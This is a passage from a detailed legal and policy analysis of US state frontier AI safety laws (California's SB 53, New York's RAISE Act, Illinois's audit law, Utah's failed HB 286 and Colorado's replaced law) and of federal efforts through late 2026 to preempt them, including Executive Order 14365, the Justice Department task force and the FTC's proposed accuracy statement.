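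The amendment removed the general duty to have safeguards and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the only parts of the bill that would have set a minimum standard regardless of what a developer promised. It also widened the law in a few respects. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that legislators also dropped wording that would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it. But without a duty to prevent the harm, a wider definition mainly increases what developers must assess and report.

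Not all lawyers saw the new framework as a weaker document. Michael Borgia, a partner at DWT, told Cybersecurity Law Report in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that it was conceptually similar to the original bill's safety protocol and put more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. That may be true of the framework, but the original bill also required safeguards separately from the protocol.

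California had made similar concessions. SB 53 followed stricter proposals that would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

### What the alignment does to the patchwork objection

In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Hochul said the amended law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". For most purposes it does, because a developer can write one framework for both states, with the same definitions, ten subjects and yearly review. Where the laws differ, meeting the stricter rule will usually satisfy both. For example, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. New York's registration and California's whistleblower channel are extra work, but they don't conflict. The patchwork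 objection was already weak for frontier developers when Congress debated the moratorium, and it is even weaker against these two laws.

It is more persuasive as a warning about the future. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's office has broad power to make rules, which California's lacks. The New York office may consider adding new reporting and publication requirements. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds independent audits from the start of 2027. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Hochul was considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms. Each of these may be a good idea on its own, but every addition by one state makes the laws less alike.

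Because the two laws impose nearly the same disclosure duties in nearly the same words, a constitutional argument that succeeded against one would probably succeed against the other. New York's original safeguard duty would have given a court a different requirement to consider.

### What each law would do if Congress acted

California included a clause in SB 53 under which the law "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The clause concedes little, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it. The words "to the extent" may help California a little, since they support an argument that a court should set aside only the part of SB 53 that federal law displaces. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, but omitting it does not protect the act from preemption.

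Another clause goes further by making SB 53 inapplicable where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The executive branch could use such a contract to displace a Californian duty without Congress or a court, for instance through secrecy terms in a defence contract. The developer would have to agree to the contract, though some might welcome such terms. The clause also applies only where complying with both the contract and the law is impossible or close to it, so it could not end the law. New York's law has no equivalent clause.

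Both states can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standard is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard is treated as compliant as long as it does so. In New York, the developer must also send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates the state law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this option.

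If Congress required reports within ten days, California could accept them because its deadline is 15 days, but New York, whose deadline is shorter, almost certainly could not. The arrangement also covers only incident reporting, so neither agency could use it to excuse a developer from the state's framework duty, even if Congress copied that duty word for word.

The effect of a federal statute would depend on its form:

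- **A floor.** The stricter state rules would stand, and developers could use the federal reporting standard if the states designated it.
- **A ceiling on safety frameworks and incident reports.** California's whistleblower protections might outlast those duties, because they sit in a separate chapter of its Labor Code and a preemption clause might not reach them. New York's registration duty would be harder to defend if the duties it supports had gone.
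- **A moratorium with no federal rule.** Neither law contains a clause that would repeal it during a freeze, so enforcement could resume afterwards unless state legislators had repealed the laws in the meantime.

Both laws have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one provision. If a court found the duty to publish a framework unconstitutional, it could still leave in place the duties to write one and comply with it. Those duties would be hard to enforce if the state never saw the document. New York might be able to fix this, because its office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly. California's agency has no such general power, so the legislature would probably have to pass a new law.

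SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule, adopted on or after 1 January 2025, that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This spares developers from having to follow different local rules within California. But the clause is severable, like the rest of the act. If a court struck down the duties SB 53 places on developers, the clause might survive and still bar cities and counties from adopting their own rules.

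### New York on the eve of the start date

New York prepared to enforce its law in the autumn of 2026. In September, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act, making him the first full-time hire at the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

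In New York, a developer that notifies the police within 24 hours of an imminent danger must still report to DIGIT within 72 hours. Summaries of internal-use risk are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Expert review could expose weak frameworks, even though DIGIT cannot reject them for being weak.

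The Act also lets the office share confidential reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes giving other states access through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials in those states could then learn of serious incidents even if their state had no frontier AI law.

In early December 2026 the RAISE Act's main duties had still not begun, so New York had no record of enforcing them. It was also unclear how the state would treat a company that ignored the registration deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a spokesperson declined to give details.

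## The December 2025 executive order and what agencies did with it

Executive Order 14365 consists mainly of instructions to federal officials. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects that companies face a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. It directs the administration to act against the most burdensome state laws until Congress sets a national standard.

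The order names only one state, Colorado. A leaked draft had also criticised SB 53, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Dropping the criticism did little to protect California, because the order still directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. Compelled disclosure is probably the most likely complaint against both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

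| Instruction | Deadline | Authority cited in the order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | None specific | Created on 9 January; merged into a broader task force in the autumn |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | A statute on the department's communications policy role | No sign of a list |
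| Commerce Department: deny some BEAD broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | The BEAD statute | No sign that any state has lost money |
| All agencies: consider conditions on discretionary grants | None | None specific | No general condition known |
| FCC: open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | None | Deadline apparently not yet running |
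| FTC: issue a policy statement on AI and deception | 11 March 2026 | The FTC Act | Proposed on 1 July; not final |
| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | None needed | Framework published on 20 March |

The legislative recommendation is the only one of these that could lead directly to a federal law overriding the states, and it has no force unless Congress acts. The order bars the advisers from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre infrastructure, or the state's own use of AI. Catastrophic risk is not among these exemptions, although the advisers could add other topics.

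### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force a day before the deadline, in a memo to all Department of Justice employees titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" under the order was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the President's policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI through light regulation. Bondi was to chair it, with members from the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

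A court cannot strike down a state law for being inconsistent with a President's policy, so the task force needs another argument. The order suggests arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The second argument has almost no basis for frontier safety, because there are no federal regulations on the subject. Mondaq compares the order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress chose to displace state rules, while the task force is seeking a similar result without a statute.

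Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, went further, saying in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress the President had "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or to punish states for passing them. He is probably right about punishment but overstates the limit on challenges, since the Justice Department regularly sues states over laws that it thinks conflict with federal law. It is less clear that the department could sue to protect a company's free-speech rights, which the company would normally have to assert itself. This could be an obstacle to a federal suit against SB 53, where compelled speech is one of the more plausible arguments.

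In a memo dated 13 October and announced on 5 November, the department created a Super Intelligence Task Force, using the term that Trump had told agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". The task force took over its predecessor's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as absorbing the unit that sues states over their AI laws.

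Most of the new body's work has little to do with the states. Its memo, quoted at length in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Only one of the memo's six items mentions the former task force, and that item also covers the department's civil suits about AI in general. Challenges to state laws may get less attention now that the lawyers assigned to them belong to a body with many other duties. But the department has not given up those challenges, and the new body also advises on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". The September order that introduced the new terminology left earlier presidential actions unaltered, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains, so Executive Order 14365 still stands.

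### The Commerce list and the steps that depend on it

The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws that conflict with the President's policy, along with laws to refer to the task force. The order does not define "onerous", but at a minimum the department had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures.

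The department missed its March deadline for the list, and there is no sign that it had published one by early December. In late November, Broadband Breakfast summarized the year's main attempts to override state AI laws and named the order, the White House's legislative framework and the FTC's proposal, but not a list. This evidence is indirect, though an official list of condemned state laws would have been hard to miss.

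The order cites the statute under which the Commerce Department advises the President on communications policy, and that statute probably allows the department to publish a list of state laws it considers onerous without new authority. The objection is to attaching consequences to the list, because the department's opinion that a law is onerous does not change anyone's legal duties.

The list could also be politically awkward. Texas and Utah have their own AI laws, and the Texas law took effect on the same day as SB 53. Naming those states would anger Republican allies, but naming only Democratic states would support the complaint that the exercise was partisan. This may partly explain the delay, though the department could just be slow.

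The order told Commerce to announce that states with listed laws could not receive "non-deployment" money, which is what remains of a state's BEAD allocation after it has paid for building networks. This broadband condition can't apply to California or New York until Commerce lists their laws. It is narrower than the condition in Cruz's bill, which put a state's entire allocation at risk, but its legal basis is weaker because Cruz was asking Congress to write his condition into the statute.

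The administration's best argument is that the BEAD statute gives Commerce some discretion over how states may use the money. But that is different from discretion to exclude a state because of an unrelated law. Courts also expect a condition on federal money to have some connection with the purpose of the spending. The order seems designed to address this problem, since it requires the notice to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. But a duty to publish a safety framework for a frontier model seems unlikely to stop anyone from laying cable in rural California. The order also limits the exclusion to what federal law allows, which might be very little.

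The order separately directs every agency to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce theirs while they receive the money. This condition does not depend on Commerce's list, so an agency could apply it to a law that the task force had challenged in court even if Commerce had never listed it. A state that signed would keep its law but suspend enforcement, which for developers would have much the same effect as a moratorium. Bullock considered this funding threat the most potent part of the order. It doesn't seem to have stopped state legislators in general, who were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

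The FCC instruction most directly targets laws like SB 53. It requires the agency's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Safety frameworks and incident reports are the kind of disclosures such a standard would cover.

The FCC has 90 days from publication of the Commerce list, so its deadline has apparently not started to run. It could start earlier, but the order cites no statute that would allow it to adopt a standard. The FCC's main powers cover communications by wire and radio, which do not include training a model or writing a safety framework. Courts have enforced this sort of limit before. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the agency's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the agency had disclaimed the authority to regulate broadband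 in that way itself. California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge from internet providers. An FCC standard for AI would therefore face a lawsuit that the states would have a good chance of winning, and the proceeding to adopt the standard could itself take a year or more.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Of the agencies with March deadlines, only the FTC produced a substantial document, and it did so sixteen weeks late. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a nine-page proposed statement, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The order had called on the agency to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

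That ban is in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead reasonable people about a matter that affects their choices. The agency has applied the ban to AI before. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, lists cases against DoNotPay, Workado and others for misrepresenting how well their products worked. He agrees with the FTC that AI is not exempt from Section 5. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that most of the agency's earlier AI work concerned advertising claims. The proposal goes further because it concerns how a company shapes a model's answers.

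The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that steering outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect may be deceptive, even when a company does it to comply with state law. Suppose a company sells employers a system for ranking job applicants and presents it as an accurate judge of who will do well. A state then prohibits systems that disadvantage protected groups, so the company adjusts the rankings without telling its customers. That adjustment may be deceptive. If so, the state law would conflict with Section 5, and the statement describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

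A customer who pays for an accurate prediction and secretly gets something else has a reasonable complaint, but that doesn't mean the state law is preempted. The FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. A company that adjusts its rankings and tells its customers can obey both laws, unless the state forbids the disclosure, which few states would have reason to do. If companies can obey both laws, the FTC would have to rely on obstacle preemption, which has been losing support at the Supreme Court.

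The agency's authority is another problem. In EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the FTC that the agency has no power to preempt state law. That may be too broad if it includes regulations, but the FTC was proposing only a policy statement, which explains how an agency intends to use its powers and doesn't bind companies or states. A court would have to decide for itself what Section 5 means and whether it conflicts with the state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal agency's view that its drug-labelling rules preempted state law, and courts have since become less deferential to agencies.

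Other critics attacked the idea of accuracy. The law firm ZwillGen argued in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC had misunderstood how companies build AI systems. A developer chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward, so there may be no neutral outputs for a later adjustment to alter. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* raised the practical difficulty that models can answer the same question differently each time, and the agency has no test for telling a mistake from deliberate steering. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. An agency that punishes a company for the viewpoint of its model's answers could face a First Amendment challenge.

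Comments closed on 31 July. By early September the FTC had given no date for a final version, according to PYMNTS, and Broadband Breakfast was still calling the statement a proposal on 29 November. Even a final statement would have a practical effect only if companies changed their behaviour for fear of an FTC case or a court accepted the theory.

### Applying the theory to misuse safeguards

The FTC's theory does not apply to most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither law directly requires a developer to change any output. Their ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is close to what Section 5 already prohibits.

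Supporters of the theory could still point to the duty to follow the framework, which would hold a developer to a promise to block requests for help with cyberattacks. A blocked answer might have been accurate, so in a sense the law makes the developer keep suppressing accurate outputs. This argument seems weak because the developer chose the limit and announced it publicly. The state is therefore enforcing a disclosure, and disclosure is the FTC's own remedy for deception.

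Limits on cyberattack help are also unlikely to count as deceptive under the ordinary test. A user who asks for working attack code and gets a refusal knows that the model has refused. Reasonable consumers probably expect a commercial model to refuse some dangerous requests, and most do not choose a model because it will help them attack a power grid. The FTC's announcement is also about companies that pursue undisclosed "ideological objectives", which its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described as a "subversion" of AI systems. Preventing a cyberattack is hard to describe as an ideological objective.

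The case is harder if a developer decides that an open refusal tells an attacker too much, and trains its model to give subtly useless answers instead. A legitimate security tester who paid for the model's full abilities could then get bad advice without knowing it. That is much closer to what the FTC has in mind. The developer would be safer if it stated publicly that it sometimes degrades answers on dangerous subjects, which it could do without revealing how. The original RAISE Act would have given the theory stronger support, because its general duty to implement safeguards would have required the limit whether or not the developer had chosen it.

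### Colorado replaces its law before a court can rule

The FTC was thinking of one state, Colorado, which in 2024 passed the first general state AI law, SB24-205. The legislature had postponed the law, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and healthcare. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in outcome between groups as well as deliberate differences in treatment. They also had to tell customers, the public and the attorney general how they handled the risk. Businesses that used the systems had to carry out yearly impact assessments.

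On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court in Colorado to block the law. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to make disclosures and to retrain or constrain its Grok model to express Colorado's view of fairness. xAI also claimed that the law burdened interstate commerce, because it would apply to any system, wherever it was located, that affected a single Colorado resident.

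Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case with a complaint of its own, and the court agreed. The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts discrimination by states. It claimed that Colorado was compelling discrimination by race, sex and religion, because a developer trying to avoid unequal outcomes might treat people differently according to their group. It also argued that Colorado was authorising such discrimination, because the law expressly exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. These arguments did not depend on the FTC's theory or on any theory of preemption.

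No court ruled on the Colorado law that xAI challenged. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, five weeks after the company sued. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and focused on automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. The new law relies mainly on giving notice, and EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast.

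The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they weren't its only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and the postponement shows that legislators had doubts too. Many people in the state already wanted to back away from the law when the federal government intervened. Seven weeks after Colorado replaced the law, the FTC published its proposal, which still used Colorado as its example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. The FTC's text does refer to the "recently revised" act, but that act relies mainly on notices, which gives a company much less reason to steer its outputs secretly than the original did.

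The episode sets no legal precedent for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The equal protection claim would not apply to them, because both laws classify developers by computing power and revenue and neither regulates how a model treats different groups. Parts of xAI's complaint could apply. Its objection to compelled disclosures fits a law that consists mostly of disclosure requirements at least as well, and a company could make an interstate commerce argument like xAI's against any state's frontier law.

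Colorado dropped its developer duties less than seven weeks before they were due to begin, although no federal statute or court judgment had forced it to. A company that had spent two years preparing for them would have wasted some money it could have saved by waiting. California and New York are less likely to give in to political pressure, partly because their governors obtained the concessions they wanted before signing. Their laws also mostly require disclosure, roughly as Colorado's revised law does, so they have less to concede short of repeal.

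### No known federal suit over the frontier laws

The federal government appears not to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, although SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The RAISE Act's main duties had not yet started, but that does not necessarily prevent a suit, since xAI sued Colorado almost twelve weeks before the state's law was due to take effect.

The Justice Department took part in one other case about a state AI law. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives a court the government's views without making the government a party. In both Colorado and Minnesota, the department joined a lawsuit that a company had already filed. If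 it keeps doing so, SB 53 will be at most risk from federal lawyers once a developer is willing to sue California in its own name. That would be awkward for a company that already publishes a safety framework and tells its customers it takes catastrophic risk seriously.

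## State legislatures and attorneys general in 2026

ABC News reported that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 despite Executive Order 14365, and that Republicans sponsored some of them. Many of these bills were narrower than earlier ones that governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked.

The administration's pressure worked better within the President's own party. AI bills stalled in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri because the administration resisted them, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). In Utah, the White House helped stop a bill that closely resembled SB 53.

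### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), in January 2026. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan" covering the same ten subjects as a safety framework under California's SB 53. It also would have adopted SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports, protected whistleblowers, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

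HB 286 would have gone further than SB 53 on children by requiring developers to have a separate protection plan for any chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. It would also have required them to report any theft or accidental release of model weights, even if nobody had yet been hurt. This is stricter than the rule in California and New York and makes more sense, since a state would want to know about a stolen model before anyone used it for an attack.

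A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January. On 12 February, the White House sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It cites no law and contains no threat of a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. White House officials had already spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any change that would satisfy them, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

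The bill never reached the Utah Senate. The House did not pass it and filed it with its failed bills on 6 March (BillTrack50, 2026). Some accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), incorrectly report that it died in the Senate. The confusion may come from Fiefia's other AI bill, on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

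It is less clear how much the memo itself mattered. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill (set it aside) a few days after the memo. But that step is dated 5 February, a week before the memo, in the action log of FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Cullimore had also warned in January that the bill could conflict with the intent of the executive order, according to Deseret News (2026). So the bill was probably in trouble before the memo, though the White House's private conversations with Fiefia may have contributed.

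Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz later said he understood the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government" what to do on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). This is a strange description of HB 286, which put duties on companies and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Other Republicans objected to the intervention. Governor Spencer Cox said regulation "should be left to the states", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March asking him to ease the pressure. In June, despite having defied the White House on AI, Fiefia won a state Senate primary with 69.5% of the vote against Dan McCay, a sitting senator who had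 been glad to see the bill fail.

Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, and Utah legislators are considering whether to add mandatory audits, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a report on a 1 December panel. But Fiefia also said at the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, Congress would be responsible for the part of HB 286 that resembles SB 53.

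The failure of HB 286 in Utah suggests that frontier safety laws will spread slowly among Republican states, even where the public wants more regulation. It is weak evidence about whether the laws in California and New York will last. To stop HB 286, Republican leaders only had to leave it on the calendar, but ending SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the same kind of pressure would require a Democratic legislature to repeal it.

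### Illinois adds an annual audit

In Illinois, by contrast, SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the two earlier laws, and it has New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

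The important addition is an annual audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with its duties on safety frameworks, release reports and truthful statements about risk. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents and any other materials it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

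The developer in the earlier example, which promised to run a classifier on every biology request and then quietly exempted a big customer, would be violating SB 53, but California's attorney general might never hear of it unless an employee came forward. An auditor in Illinois would have a fair chance of finding the exemption, and the company would know this before granting it. The audit therefore strengthens the part of these laws that holds companies to specific promises.

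The Illinois law does much less about weak promises. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said that a company could follow its framework fully, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The company also chooses and pays its own auditor. The law tries to limit this conflict of interest by forbidding either side to hold a financial interest in the other and by barring any link between the fee and the findings, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

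New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The industry split in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI still wanted the federal government to lead, but its representative told state senators that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel".

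These two companies may have given up little by supporting audits. SB 53 already obliges them to follow their published frameworks, so an audit adds a fee and, if it goes badly, some embarrassment. A rival that had neglected its framework would have more to fear. The delay until 2028 also gives everybody time to work out what a competent audit of a frontier model involves, which nobody has really settled.

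In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont also signed a broad AI law, SB 5, despite the order and industry opposition. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked Lamont in May to veto it. CCIA warned that the bill risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA represents technology companies in general, so its opposition is not good evidence of what the frontier developers wanted.

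### Whether more state laws make each one safer

A third frontier law helps the first two most in the courts. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits, so an appeals court ruling against SB 53 would not bind courts hearing cases about the other two laws. To escape the framework duty everywhere, a developer would have to win three times, or once in the Supreme Court. The laws' similar wording would help a challenger in the later cases, but a developer released from California's framework requirement would still face New York's from January 2027 and Illinois's as well from 2028.

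Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard, because developers operate the same models in those states and across the country. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. The exact share matters less than it might for a product that companies can sell in different versions, because a framework published for one state is public in all of them, and a developer is unlikely to assess a model's bioweapons capability separately for each state.

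Despite this redundancy, Congress could displace all three laws with one clause. But as more states pass laws, more politicians have one of their own to defend, including the Illinois Republicans who voted for SB 315. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze proposed in the House.

But every new law also gives the industry another example of inconsistency. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advised developers to use the time before 2028 to plan how to fit the Illinois requirements into any compliance programmes they already have for California and New York. At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that states could define AI products differently, and argued for one standard for all 50 states.

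CCIA's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, rather than frontier safety laws alone. Rules on automated decisions might well slow a hospital's adoption of AI, but requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework seems unlikely to.

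TechNet's complaint about audits is a better argument for a federal rule. If Utah and other states require audits but define qualified auditors and compliance differently, a developer could have to pay for several overlapping reviews. A national auditing standard would be cheaper and probably better.

On balance, the spread of similar laws seems to make Congress less likely to preempt them without a replacement and more likely to replace them with a federal law. Three states have adopted much the same text, and two leading developers have supported its strictest version. Copying that text would be easier for Congress than writing a new one, and preempting the state laws without a replacement would be harder to defend than the moratorium was in mid-2025, before any state had enacted a frontier safety law.

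### Suits under general law

Developers are also being sued under state laws that are not specific to AI. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new models, Boston 25 News reported. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. State attorneys general have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI, and eight states filed suits in October 2026.

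A court seems very unlikely to halt the whole industry's research at the request of four nonprofits. But these cases do not depend on SB 53 and could continue if it were no longer in force.

Preemption proposals usually leave general consumer and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) in place. The 2025 House moratorium had an exception meant to spare generally applicable law, the Blackburn deal exempted laws on deceptive practices, and the leading 2026 House bill preserves general law. The White House has said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers.

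The patchwork argument hardly applies to negligence and deception claims, because carmakers and drug companies already live with 50 states' rules on both. An AI company would have to explain why it deserves an immunity that they lack. Abolishing these claims would also give injured people little or nothing in return, which few politicians want to defend. Attorneys general of both parties use the deception statutes against every kind of business and would resist losing them.

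Under *Geier*, a state injury claim can fail despite a savings clause if it conflicts with the purpose of a federal rule. If Congress deliberately left developers free to choose their own safeguards, a company could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for choosing a weak one.

If SB 53 were preempted but general state law still applied, a state could bring a deception claim against the developer that exempted its big customer from the classifier if the company kept telling the public that the classifier covered everyone. But without a duty to publish anything, the company could avoid that claim by saying less about its safeguards. A negligence claim would normally have to wait until someone was hurt. The victims would then need to show that a working classifier would probably have stopped the attacker, and the company would argue that the attacker was to blame.

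Such a case could cost a company far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Tort law may well be the stronger deterrent for an accident or attack that kills a few people and that lawyers can trace to a particular model. It is weaker for the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster costs its owners nothing extra. Executives may also heavily discount a lawsuit that might arrive in ten years.

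General law would also be weaker without SB 53. Published frameworks help a jury judge what a reasonable developer does by letting it compare the defendant's safeguards with those of its competitors. Plaintiffs can also check whether the developer kept a specific promise in its framework. A company with no duty to assess catastrophic risks might write fewer assessments, because a document that identifies a danger could be used against it in a later trial.

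## Constitutional challenges in the courts in 2026

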